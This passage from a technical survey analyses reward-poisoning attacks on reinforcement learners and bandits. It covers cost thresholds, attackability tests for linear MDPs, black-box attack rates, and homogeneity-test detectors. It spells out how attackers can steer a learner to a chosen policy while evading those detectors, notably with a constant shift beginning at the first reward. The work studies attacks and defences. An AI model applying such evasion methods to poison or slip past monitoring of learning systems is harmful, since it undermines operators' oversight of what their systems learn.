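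Zhang and colleagues obtain the upper threshold by constructing such an attack. It raises the values of target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the others by the same amount. Each reward has to change by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ to move its own action's value, and by up to $\gamma\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ more to offset the change in the next state's value. The total is at most $\Delta$, so the attack stays within the cap, and it closes any gap smaller than $2\Delta/(1+\gamma)$.

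In the earlier two-state example, where staying is worth 10 and moving 9, both $g$ and $G$ are 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are 0.05 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.95. The true threshold for a fixed attack is 0.5, because raising the reward for moving by 0.5 and lowering the reward for staying by 0.5 makes them equal. The formulas don't settle whether a fixed attack works between 0.05 and 0.95. $\Delta_3$ is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times $\Delta_2$, which is 19 times at a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 times at 0.99. In a bandit there are no later rewards, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the two thresholds are equal. In the two-arm example with a gap of 0.3, both are 0.15, the cap that left the planner with a tie.

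The lower thresholds apply only in the long run, to Q-learning with a learning rate that shrinks at a standard pace. A learner may follow the wrong policy for a long time before its estimates converge. The thresholds can also be very small. In the two-state example, an observer relying on $\Delta_1$ would have to rule out changes of 0.05 to rewards of 0 and 1, which is difficult if the rewards are noisy.

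### Rewards with a floor and a ceiling

A cap limits how much an attack can change a reward, whereas many systems limit the values the reward can take. For example, a click is 0 or 1, and a rating has a lowest and a highest value. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare rewards that must stay between 0 and 1 with rewards that can take any value in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner goes through $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each.

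They prove that when rewards are bounded, changing rewards alone cannot guarantee success, even for an attacker who knows the environment. Their proof is an example with two states and two steps. In each state the learner can stay or switch to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching earns 1 from either. The attacker wants the learner always to stay, but the attack has to be non-target-only, so it cannot change the rewards for staying.

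A learner that starts in state 1 and stays there for both steps earns 0.5. If it switches to state 2 and then stays there, it earns the switching reward plus 0.6. The attacker cannot lower the switching reward below 0, so switching is always worth at least 0.6, and the target policy of staying in state 1 can never be best. Without this limit, a switching reward of −0.2 would be low enough, because switching would then be worth only 0.4.

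The same floor on rewards hinders the attacker much less in a bandit, where the attacker can lower every other arm's reward to 0, so any target arm with a mean reward above 0 becomes the best. In an MDP, an unwanted action can lead to a better state, and a non-target-only attack cannot change what the learner earns by following the target policy from that state.

The result also depends on the ban on changing the target policy's rewards. Rangi and colleagues impose the ban to keep the total cost sublinear, but it is not always necessary. Suppose every episode in the example starts in state 1. The target policy then never reaches state 2, so the attacker could lower the reward for staying there from 0.6 to 0.2 and incur a cost only after the learner departs from the target policy. Switching would be worth 0.2 in total and staying 0.5, and the total cost would be sublinear. If a fixed share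 of episodes starts in state 2, the attacker incurs a cost in each of them and the total cost is linear. Where the episodes start therefore determines whether bounded rewards protect this learner from a low-cost attack.

Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change rewards by any amount can install any target policy in any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, at a total cost of the same order, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the guarantee relies on very large individual changes. To make sure an unwanted action looks bad, the attacker has to impose a penalty that outweighs the best rewards the learner could collect in the rest of the episode. With 100 steps per episode, average rewards between 0 and 1 and a target action worth 0.5, the poisoned reward at the first step would be about −98.6 for a margin of 0.1. An observer who saw that reward once would know something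 was wrong, however slowly the total cost grew.

Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can always succeed at a total cost of order $\sqrt{T}$, even if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. No attack can guarantee success at a lower order, because a known learning algorithm keeps its regret sublinear against any attack whose total cost grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

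### Rewards that cannot move independently

So far, the attacker could lower one action's reward without changing any other. This works against a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. A learner with too many states for that has to generalise, so changing one reward also affects its estimates for other states and actions.

The simplest model of this is a linear MDP. A vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ known features describes each state-action pair. The reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h \rangle$, the sum of the features weighted by the vector $\theta_h$. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

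A bandit with three arms and two features shows how this restricts the attacker:

| Arm | Features | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The learner's estimate for C is the average of its estimates for A and B, whatever weights it fits, so the attacker cannot make C look strictly better than both, and cannot make this learner prefer C by a margin. The attacker can make the learner prefer B, the worst arm, by poisoning A's rewards so that the first weight drops from 0.8 to 0. The learner then estimates rewards of 0 for A, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for B. An arm with a higher true reward is therefore not necessarily an easier target.

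Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into a test for any linear MDP. The attacker looks for poisoned weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin:

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta_1^\dagger,\dots,\theta_H^\dagger} \;\; & \epsilon \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi_\dagger(s), \\
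& \big\langle \theta_h^\dagger - \theta_h, \; \phi(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) \big\rangle = 0, \\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt{d} .
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints apply at every step to every state that the target policy visits with positive probability. The first requires the target action's value to exceed every alternative's by $\epsilon$, where $Q_{\theta^\dagger}$ denotes action values under the poisoned rewards. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, which makes the attack non-target-only. The third keeps the weights within the size that linear MDP theory normally assumes. Since the target policy fixes the transitions, the action values are linear in the poisoned weights. The problem is therefore convex, and standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions.

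Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable for a given target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack with sublinear total cost makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes. They prove that an environment is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is positive.

One direction follows from the regret argument for online attacks. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker uses the poisoned weights to compute the reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The learner's regret limits the number of departures, and the limit on the weights bounds the attack cost of each one, so the total cost is sublinear.

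For the other direction, suppose that $\epsilon^*$ is negative but an attack succeeds with a total change to the rewards that is sublinear in the number of episodes $T$. The learner then takes the target actions in nearly all episodes. Because the total change is small compared with $T$, its effect on the learner's average rewards for those actions vanishes, and the learner's estimates for them approach the true values. The learner still chooses the target actions, so it must rate no alternative higher. Its estimates therefore give weights that satisfy the constraints with $\epsilon$ at least 0, which contradicts the assumption that the largest possible $\epsilon$ is negative.

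The limit on the weights does not keep rewards between 0 and 1. In the three-arm example, it would let the attacker lower the first weight to −1.4, which raises B's margin from 0.1 to 0.8. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their theorem covers the stay-or-switch example with an optimum of −0.1, which is correct if the reward for switching cannot fall below 0 and the target policy visits both states. With the limit on the weights alone, the attacker could lower that reward to −0.6, and the optimum would be positive, which would change the verdict. They note that a cap on each change can replace the limit on the weights, so an assessor should use whichever restriction the real reward signal has.

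### What a verdict of "robust" covers

When $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust, meaning that a low-cost attack fails even when the learner has no special defences. An environment counts as attackable only if every no-regret learner in it is vulnerable, so one resistant learner is enough to make it robust, and other learners in it may still be vulnerable. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits the weights by least squares and adds an exploration bonus.

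In the three-arm example, LSVI-UCB would choose C only in a tie, because both its estimate and its bonus for C are at most the average of those for A and B. Ordinary UCB keeps a separate average for each arm and ignores the features, so the attack by Jun and colleagues would make it pull C in almost every round, at a total cost that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An assessor therefore has to know which algorithm the system runs, as well as the environment and the target.

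Even LSVI-UCB needs a change before the proof applies. The original adds a regularisation constant of 1, which pulls the fitted weights slightly towards zero. In the altered version, the constant is $4HS\sqrt{dt}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $t$ the episode. With 20 states, 10 steps and 10 features, this constant outweighs the data until about 6.4 million episodes have passed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the altered algorithm still has sublinear regret, but it learns much more slowly than the original. Their proof of protection covers only the very long run.

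The contradiction above shows only that a successful attack would make $\epsilon$ at least 0, so it does not rule out an attack when $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero. The argument for that case covers only attacks of the kind the program describes, in which the poisoned rewards are linear in the features and the target actions' rewards do not change. An attack outside this class might still succeed.

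A finding that a system is robust also applies to only one target policy. The three-arm bandit, for example, is robust against an attacker who wants C but not against one who wants B. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of acceptable target policies, provided they all visit the same states, so an attacker who cannot install its first choice can look for a close substitute. An assessor worried about a type of harm, rather than one exact policy, would need to test every policy that causes it.

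### Tests on Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their theory on three simulated control tasks using CTRL, a method that learns features that make a task approximately linear. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the learner has to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, and the attacker wanted the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees.

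CTRL produces different features each time it runs, so the same task can be labelled attackable in one run and robust in another. The researchers ran it until they had 100 representations labelled attackable and 100 labelled robust for each task. They then attacked a learner on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the representation.

They fitted a straight line to the running total of the attack cost over the first 500 episodes and checked whether later totals lay mostly below it, which they took as a sign of sublinear growth. They also checked whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted, such as moving backwards on average.

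The results for representations with a positive $\epsilon^*$ were close to perfect:

| Labelled attackable | Total cost levelled off | Learner adopted the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% |

For the rest, the prediction was that the attack would fail:

| Labelled robust | Total cost did not level off | Learner did not adopt the target behaviour |
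|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 95% | 93% |

The label clearly helps predict how an attack will turn out, but its errors are more common among representations labelled robust, where they matter most to a defender. In 12 of the 100 MountainCar representations labelled robust, the learner still adopted the attacker's behaviour. Success at a high cost doesn't contradict the theory, which rules out only attacks with a sublinear total cost, so a "robust" label doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

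The test of sublinear growth is crude. An attack cost of 1 per episode at first and 0.9 per episode after that would pass it, although the total grows linearly. A total that grew at a steady rate would lie on the line and give no clear answer. The behavioural check is more convincing for these three tasks. The researchers also tried FrozenLake, a grid game in which the learner has to reach a gift in one corner. They counted that attack as successful whenever the learner failed to reach the gift, which would include a learner that had learned nothing.

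They also plotted the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy over time. Both policies were neural networks, and the distance was the $\ell_2$ norm of the difference between their weights. This is a poor measure of behaviour because networks with very different weights can act alike. Reordering the units inside a network, for example, changes its weights but not what it does. The researchers assumed that similar weights go with similar behaviour, and they didn't compare the two policies' outputs directly because that takes too much computation. They based the percentages in the tables on behaviour instead, partly because the weight distance was so volatile.

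A more serious problem is that the labels describe the learned representation, not the task. Half-Cheetah itself cannot be both attackable and robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may guarantee nothing about the original environment, although they conclude that the test predicts attack success there. They got the variety they needed by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand, so some representations may have been poor approximations. If a representation cannot express running backwards well, the attack will fail, but so would an honest attempt to teach that behaviour. Training the learner openly on rewards for the target behaviour would help show whether an attack failed because of robustness or because of a poor representation.

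They also measured how errors in the inputs affect the label, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. With strong noise in the reward weights, the sign of $\epsilon^*$ stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where it had been clearly positive or negative, but in only 60% of cases where $\epsilon^*$ was within 0.1 of zero. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even slight noise in the features often changed it. The result for features is the most worrying because the features in the control tasks are estimates. An assessor could repeat the calculation for several learned representations and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the label is unreliable.

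### The cost of not knowing the environment

A black-box attacker has to learn about the environment while it attacks, and the mistakes it makes during this period add to the attack's cost. In bandits the extra cost is small, because the attacker only has to estimate a few averages. In an MDP it may also have to learn where actions lead.

Three results give rates for this case. They concern different settings, and the rates leave out logarithmic factors except where they are written:

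| Result | Who the attacker faces | Rewards | Order of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | $L$ learners, one after another, $T$ steps each | Unbounded | $T \log L + L\sqrt{T}$ |
| Rangi and colleagues, 2022 | One learner, $T$ episodes | Unbounded | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, 2026 | One learner in a linear MDP, $T$ episodes | Between 0 and 1 | $T^{3/4}$ |

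Rangi and colleagues derive the rate in the first row, which Rakhsha and colleagues do not state, from the latter's results for learners with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The term $T \log L$ comes from exploration and is linear in the length of training, so for a fixed number of learners the average cost per step does not approach zero. It becomes small only when the attacker can spread it over many learners, and the attack does not work when there is only one learner.

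The second result removes that term. The attack by Rangi and colleagues could target each of the $L$ learners separately, for a total cost of order $L\sqrt{T}$. With 100 learners and a million rounds each, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000, compared with about 4.7 million for the 2021 attack. The total is lower because the attacker estimates only the rewards and never learns the transition probabilities, compensating with the very large penalties described above. It still needs to know a range that contains the average rewards. Compared with an attack that uses full knowledge of the environment, the total cost is higher only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$, but single changes are much larger.

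The attacker loses that option when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a sublinear rate for this case, but only under many conditions. The attacker knows the features, and the learner belongs to a family of optimistic algorithms similar to UCRL. Some set of states must contain every starting point, and no action may lead out of it. The learner's experience must be varied enough for accurate estimates, and the attacker must find a large enough margin both while it learns and afterwards. They also assume a limit on how much the early tampering disturbs the learner later.

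The exponent comes from a trade-off. If the attacker spends $T_1$ episodes learning, the main terms in the bound grow with $\sqrt{T\,T_1}$ and $T/\sqrt{T_1}$. A longer learning period causes more disturbance, which raises the first term, while a shorter one leaves larger errors, which raise the second. Setting $T_1$ to about $\sqrt{T}$ makes both terms of order $T^{3/4}$. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{3/4}$ is about 31,600.

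This bound is uninformative for any realistic length of training because the factors multiplying $T^{3/4}$ are so large. The bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4}$, and for 20 states, 10 steps and 10 features those factors multiply to 200,000. Changing every reward by the maximum of 1 would give an attack cost of only 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the total cost of that attack only after about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ episodes. The attack cost may well be far lower in practice, but an assessor cannot work out how much lower from the theorem.

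If the attacker fails to find a large enough margin, the procedure labels the environment "non-attackable". Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that this label means only that their method failed with the available data, and that another attack might work. Their tables also do not measure how much harder the attack is with less knowledge, since the results come from attackers who knew the whole representation.

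### Fixed budgets against deep learners

The theory above covers learners that use tables or known features. The evidence for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates values or chooses actions, comes mainly from experiments with a fixed attack budget.

In 2022, Xu, Zeng and Singh attacked such learners without knowing their algorithms or the dynamics of the environment, aiming only to make them perform badly. In standard control tasks and simulated robots, learners ended up with low-performing policies after the attacker changed the rewards at only a small fraction of the training steps. Xu and Singh's 2025 attack has a harder goal, which is to steer the learner towards a chosen target policy. It also works without knowledge of the environment, within limits on both the total change to the rewards and the largest single change, and they report success with a variety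 of tasks, learners and target policies. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used this attack as the baseline for their experiments.

These results show that an attacker can poison a deep learner without inside knowledge, but they do not establish the least cost of an attack. An attack that succeeds at some budget gives an upper limit on that cost, but a failed attack does not give a lower limit, because a better one might succeed with the same budget. A budget for one length of training also does not show whether the cost would grow with $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{3/4}$ or $T$ in a longer run. To learn that, an assessor would have to repeat the attack over several training lengths and find the smallest budget that succeeds at each.

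## Adding a detector to the problem

Bringing an observer into the cost calculation makes stealth a separate condition:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the learner adopts } \pi_\dagger \;\text{ and }\; \Pr[\text{the test ever raises an alarm}] \le \delta .$$

Here $C$ is the total attack cost and $\delta$ is the learner's false-alarm limit. The solution depends on which test the learner uses to detect attacks. Wang and colleagues chose a test for bandits and worked out which attacks are still possible against it.

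### Checking whether one arm's rewards belong together

Their test borrows an idea that hydrologists use on rainfall records. If nobody tampers with an arm, all its rewards come from a single distribution, and the running average should settle around one value. A homogeneity test looks for signs that it does not. After each pull, the learner takes the arm's average so far and draws an interval around it that extends by

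$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \log \frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}$$

on either side, where $n$ is the number of pulls of that arm, $N$ the number of arms and $\sigma$ the noise in the rewards. The intervals get narrower as data come in. The learner raises an alarm as soon as the intervals for any one arm have no point in common.

The formula follows from the false-alarm limit. If the noise is no more extreme than normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ genuine rewards misses the true mean by $\beta(n)$ or more with probability at most $6\delta / (\pi^2 N n^2)$. The sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the chance of this ever happening is at most $\delta/N$ for a given arm and at most $\delta$ for any of the $N$ arms. If no such miss occurs, all of an arm's intervals contain its true mean, and so they share a point. The limit therefore covers the entire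 run, however long it is, but the learner has to know $\sigma$.

In the two-arm example, the means are 0.8 and 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta(1)$ is 0.312. Suppose the first reward from the better arm is exactly 0.8 and the attacker does not change it, then keeps that arm's average at 0.4, which gives the target arm a margin of 0.1.

| Pulls of the better arm | Average | $\beta(n)$ | Interval |
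|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.312 | 0.488 to 1.112 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.150 to 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.262 to 0.538 |
| 31 | 0.4 | 0.087 | 0.313 to 0.487 |

The interval at the 31st pull ends just below the start of the first one, so the learner raises the alarm. A UCB learner would reach that pull after roughly 500 rounds, so an attack meant to last a million rounds would fail almost at once.

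Because the test works with averages, it is poor at catching isolated outliers. If the learner has 100 genuine rewards from the better arm and the next one is −0.6, fourteen standard deviations below the mean, the average falls by only 0.014. $\beta(n)$ is 0.053 at that point, so the test raises no alarm. A simple filter for implausible rewards would catch the change immediately.

### Why an undetected attack may have to fail

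The first interval limits how low the better arm's average can go. In the example, the lower end of that interval is 0.488, and the upper end of every later interval must be at least that high. The average therefore cannot fall below $0.488 - \beta(n)$, which rises towards 0.488 as $\beta(n)$ shrinks towards zero.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about UCB1, the version of UCB from the earlier examples. Let $\hat r_1$ be the first reward the learner receives from the arm it pulls first, and $\mu_\dagger$ the target arm's true mean. If $\hat r_1$ exceeds $\mu_\dagger$ by more than $\beta(1)$, let $g = \hat r_1 - \mu_\dagger - \beta(1)$. As long as the test has not detected the attack, the number of times the learner pulls the target arm in $T$ rounds is at most

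$$\max\left\{ \frac{3C}{g}, \;\; \frac{81\sigma^2 \log T}{g^2}, \;\; \Big(\frac{\pi^2 N}{3\delta}\Big)^{2/5} \right\}$$

with probability at least $1 - 1/T^3$. If the total cost $C$ grows sublinearly, so does this limit, and the learner pulls the target arm in a vanishing share of rounds. An attack cannot then be cheap, successful and undetected.

The proof compares UCB1's exploration bonus with $\beta(n)$, the leeway the test allows at small $n$. After the first few rounds (seven, in the example), the bonus is always larger than $\beta(n)$, so the better arm's average plus bonus stays above 0.488 however far the attacker lowers that average within the test's limits. The target arm can compete only if the attacker raises its rewards or while its own bonus is large, and that bonus shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often.

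If the target arm's mean were 0.4 instead of 0.5, $g$ would be about 0.088, and the limit on the arm's pulls over a million rounds would be the larger of $34C$ and about 1,460. An attack with a total cost of 500 would get at most about 17,000 pulls of the target arm, under 2% of the total. Getting the learner to pull it 990,000 times would require an attack cost of at least 29,000, and this minimum grows in proportion to the length of the run. The test therefore rules out low-cost success, but the attacker could still succeed by raising the target arm's rewards by about 0.09 at every pull, at a total cost of around 90,000.

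A parallel theorem for $\epsilon$-greedy is much less useful in practice. It is true in the limit but gives no information about any run that a real system could complete. It holds with probability at least $1 - \eta - T^{-3.5} - 1/\log T$, where $\eta$ is a small number the analyst chooses, and the last term alone is 7% after a million rounds. One constant in its bound grows exponentially and exceeds $10^{90}$ when the target is 0.4.

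The weakness can affect actual runs as well as the proof, because an $\epsilon$-greedy learner has no bonus to offset the test's leniency at small $n$. In the example, the test allows an average below 0.4 until the better arm's 31st pull. If the learner explores with probability $6/t$, it needs very roughly 50,000 rounds to make that many pulls. Until then, an attacker could keep it on a target arm with a mean of 0.4 without being detected, so a run of 10,000 rounds would probably end before the test made any difference. These figures are rough calculations from the formulas, and individual runs would vary a good deal by chance.

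### What the test does to the cost of the two-arm attack

With the target at its usual 0.5, the theorem's condition just fails. The first reading exceeds the target's mean by 0.3, and $\beta(1)$ is 0.312. Wang and colleagues prove that when the gap is below $\beta(1)$, there is an attack that succeeds with high probability against both UCB1 and $\epsilon$-greedy. Its cost grows with $\log T$, and the test detects it with probability at most $\delta$.

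The attack is still possible, but it costs far more with the test in place. The long-run floor of 0.488 leaves a margin of only 0.012 below the target arm. If the better arm's average stays at the lowest level the test allows, a UCB learner pulls that arm very roughly 1,600 times in a million rounds, and the total cost is near 500. Without the test, a margin of 0.1 took 124 pulls and cost 50, and larger margins cost even less. The table shows the same calculation for other first readings and false-alarm limits.

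| First reading | $\delta$ | Long-run floor | Pulls of the better arm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.388 | 31 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.488 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.588 | out of reach | out of reach |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.440 | 86 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.511 | out of reach | out of reach |

These numbers are illustrative. They leave out the noise in the averages and the target arm's remaining bonus, which matter when the margin is as small as 0.012. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove is much looser in that case, allowing about 8,100 pulls and a cost of about 10,000.

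The outcome depends on the first reward, which is noisy. A difference of one standard deviation in that reward changes the attack cost from 15 to 500, and a further standard deviation makes the target unreachable. If rewards are normally distributed and the first one is genuine, it exceeds the threshold of 0.812 about 45% of the time. For a target arm with a mean of 0.4, the threshold is 0.712 and the first reward exceeds it 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a long enough run, the chance of detecting an attack that reliably succeeds is at least about as high as the chance of exceeding the threshold. The test therefore protects best against attacks whose target is much worse than the best arm. These do the most damage per round, but an attacker whose target is closer to the best arm has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

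The false-alarm limit matters almost as much. If a defender lowers $\delta$ from 5% to 1% to reduce false alarms, the attack's cost falls from about 500 to about 36. Raising $\delta$ to 10% makes the attack impossible. Wang and colleagues cautiously assume that the attacker knows $\delta$. An attacker who guessed 1% when the learner used 5% would lower the average too far and trigger the alarm.

### The simulations

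Wang and colleagues checked the theory on simulated bandits with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and 30 arms over 20,000. They drew the arms' means from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, set the noise to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

They first ran the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues on ten bandits, in which one arm's lead over the target ranged from an eighth of $\beta(1)$ to 64 times $\beta(1)$. The test detected the attack with high probability throughout. This is better than the theorem guarantees when the lead is small, probably because the arms' means were spread ten times as widely as the noise. Several other arms were therefore likely to lead the target by a large amount, and tampering with any of them can trigger detection. The simulations are weaker evidence about detection when the arms are nearly equal, as in the two-arm example.

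The detector caught the attack on UCB1 almost as soon as the learner had tried every arm once. At that stage the attacker's safety allowance is still large, so the attacker pushes the other arms' averages far down. Detection times varied more for $\epsilon$-greedy. Wang and colleagues had set this learner to choose at random for the first 5,000 rounds with 10 arms and the first 15,000 with 30, so it did not act on its estimates for at least half of each run.

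They then compared the 2018 attack with their own, which was designed to stay within the test's limits, for leads of half, one and two times $\beta(1)$. Their attack ran to the end without detection. The number of target pulls for the 2018 attack stopped rising early only because they stopped counting at the alarm. Their paper does not cover what a learner should do after an alarm, and an alarm protects the learner only if someone acts on it.

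The experiment that most clearly confirms the theory fixed the gap between the first reading and the target's mean. Target pulls grew in proportion to time when the gap was 0.8 times $\beta(1)$, but the attack failed when it was 1.2 times $\beta(1)$.

### Learners that the theorems do not protect

A similar limit does not hold for every sensible learner. Wang and colleagues construct a randomised bandit algorithm whose regret grows only with $\log T$, and prove that an attacker can make it pull any target arm in nearly every round, in any environment, at a total attack cost of order $\log T$ and almost always without detection. They designed the algorithm for this proof and nobody would deploy it, but the result rules out any general claim that low regret plus a homogeneity test makes a bandit learner safe.

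They still prove a weaker guarantee for learners whose regret is certain to stay low, in a long enough run, whenever each arm's average stays close to a fixed value. UCB1 is one such learner. The threshold for this guarantee is $2\beta(1)$, or about 0.62 in the example, so it would only rule out target arms with a mean below about 0.18. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data, satisfies only a looser condition, in which regret stays low with high probability. A stealthy attack defeats a second artificial learner that also satisfies this looser condition. This doesn't show that Thompson sampling is vulnerable, but none of these results rules out a stealthy attack on it.

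### A constant shift from the first round

Every protective result above depends on $\hat r_1$, the first reward the learner receives, including any tampering. In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker can change the reward in any round, including the first, although they describe the first reward as out of anyone's control.

If the attacker subtracts 0.4 from every reward of the better arm, starting with the first, the learner receives rewards with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, just as it would from an unattacked arm with that mean. The intervals and the point they share all move down by 0.4, so the test still raises an alarm with probability at most $\delta$, as it would without an attack.

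This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose condition fails because the first reading is now around 0.4, below the target arm's mean of 0.5. Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about the first arm, although their proof uses the same property for other non-target arms. The attack therefore takes about 124 pulls and costs about 50, the same as without the test.

A lower-cost attack also passes the test. In the earlier example, a single change of about 1.4 was enough to keep a UCB learner away from the better arm for a million rounds. If the attacker makes that change to the arm's first reward, the learner never pulls that arm again, so a consistency test has no second reward to compare with the first. The attack with the lowest total cost is therefore undetectable by this test, though anyone who knew roughly what rewards to expect from the arm would easily notice it.

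The fixed attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues on environments with several states also leave the rewards consistent, so the argument extends to them. It also covers rewards that cannot shift by an arbitrary amount. For example, if an attacker cancels each click on an article with probability one half, the remaining clicks still look like those of an ordinary, less popular article.

The homogeneity test catches attackers whose tampering changes over time. Attackers who start without knowledge of the environment, like Alice, tend to behave this way, as do those who arrive after training has begun. An attacker who knows the environment in advance can avoid the test. One who doesn't can also avoid it by choosing a shift far larger than necessary, but the resulting rewards will look absurd to anyone with outside knowledge.

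No test that uses only the better arm's own rewards can do any better against a constant shift, because an honest environment could produce the same data. Detection needs an outside reference, such as records from before the attacker had access or a sample of rewards traced back to their source. The smaller the gap the attacker has to close, the more accurate the reference must be. In the two-arm example, the shift is at least 0.3, and ten trusted rewards would expose it because their average has a standard error of 0.03. If the better arm led by only 0.01, it would take 400 trusted rewards to bring the standard error down to half that lead.

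Rewards can change without an attack, for example when readers lose interest in an article. A reference for an arm's rewards can then go out of date, and the homogeneity test's assumption that those rewards all come from one distribution can fail. Suppose the better arm's true mean falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after 100 pulls. The test raises an alarm about 34 pulls later, but the learner cannot tell from the alarm whether the change is genuine or someone has tampered with the rewards. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) studies learners whose arms change abruptly at unknown times, with no attacker involved, and adds detectors to catch the changes. Alarms are normal for such a learner, so an attacker could hide among the genuine changes.

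### Limiting the information an attack gives away

An attacker or an assessor can measure how much evidence an attack gives to the best possible test, rather than choosing a specific test. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) applies this approach to a different attack, in which the adversary replaces a fixed policy's actions before they reach the environment. The victim observes the states and its intended actions, but not the replacements.

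They object to the usual practice of capping the size of the changes, partly because the victim may have no reference to compare each signal with. A cap also ignores the environment's dynamics. A small change to an action may lead to a state that should almost never follow, while a large one may have effects that look like ordinary noise.

Their alternative measures the average evidence per step. If $P(s,a,s')$ is the normal probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $P^\phi(s,a,s')$ the probability under the attack, the information rate is

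$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[ \sum_{s'} P^\phi(s,a,s') \log \frac{P^\phi(s,a,s')}{P(s,a,s')} \Big] .$$

The logarithm measures how strongly one observed move favours the hypothesis of an attack over the hypothesis of normal operation, and $I$ is its average over the states and actions that occur in the long run. A classical result in statistics shows that an observer who tolerates one false alarm every $\overline{T}$ steps on average has a worst-case expected detection delay of at least about $\log(\overline{T})/I$ when $\overline{T}$ is large. The CUSUM method, which keeps a running total of the evidence and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, comes close to this limit. Halving $I$ therefore doubles this minimum delay, whichever test the victim uses.

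This gives the assessor a least-detectability problem as well as the least-cost one. Russo and Proutiere fix how far the attack must lower the victim's average reward, then minimise the information $I$ rather than the size of the changes. They use an upper bound on $I$, which makes the problem a linear program, so the true minimum could be lower than the one they compute. The best attacks are generally random, because a fixed replacement leaves a more regular pattern.

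One test used a model of a shop that orders stock to meet uncertain demand. One attack had a cap on how far it could change an order, and the other had a cap on information. With the caps set so that both did about the same damage, the information-limited attack took roughly three times as long to detect. This is direct evidence that a limit on size is a poor substitute for a limit on detectability, though it comes from a single small problem, and the attacks altered actions rather than rewards. *Illusory Attacks* (2022), a later work in the same tradition, describes attacks on sequential decision-makers that remain undetectable even with a large budget.

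But the measure fails if it is applied unchanged to reward poisoning. A poisoned learner still takes the actions it chooses, and the transition probabilities are the same with and without the attack, so $I$ is zero however much the attacker alters the rewards. Russo and Proutiere assume that the victim computes the reward from the state and its intended action, but they note that the observer could monitor the rewards too if they arrive from outside. The rewards then have to be random, because otherwise one altered reward would prove tampering to anyone who knew the true value.

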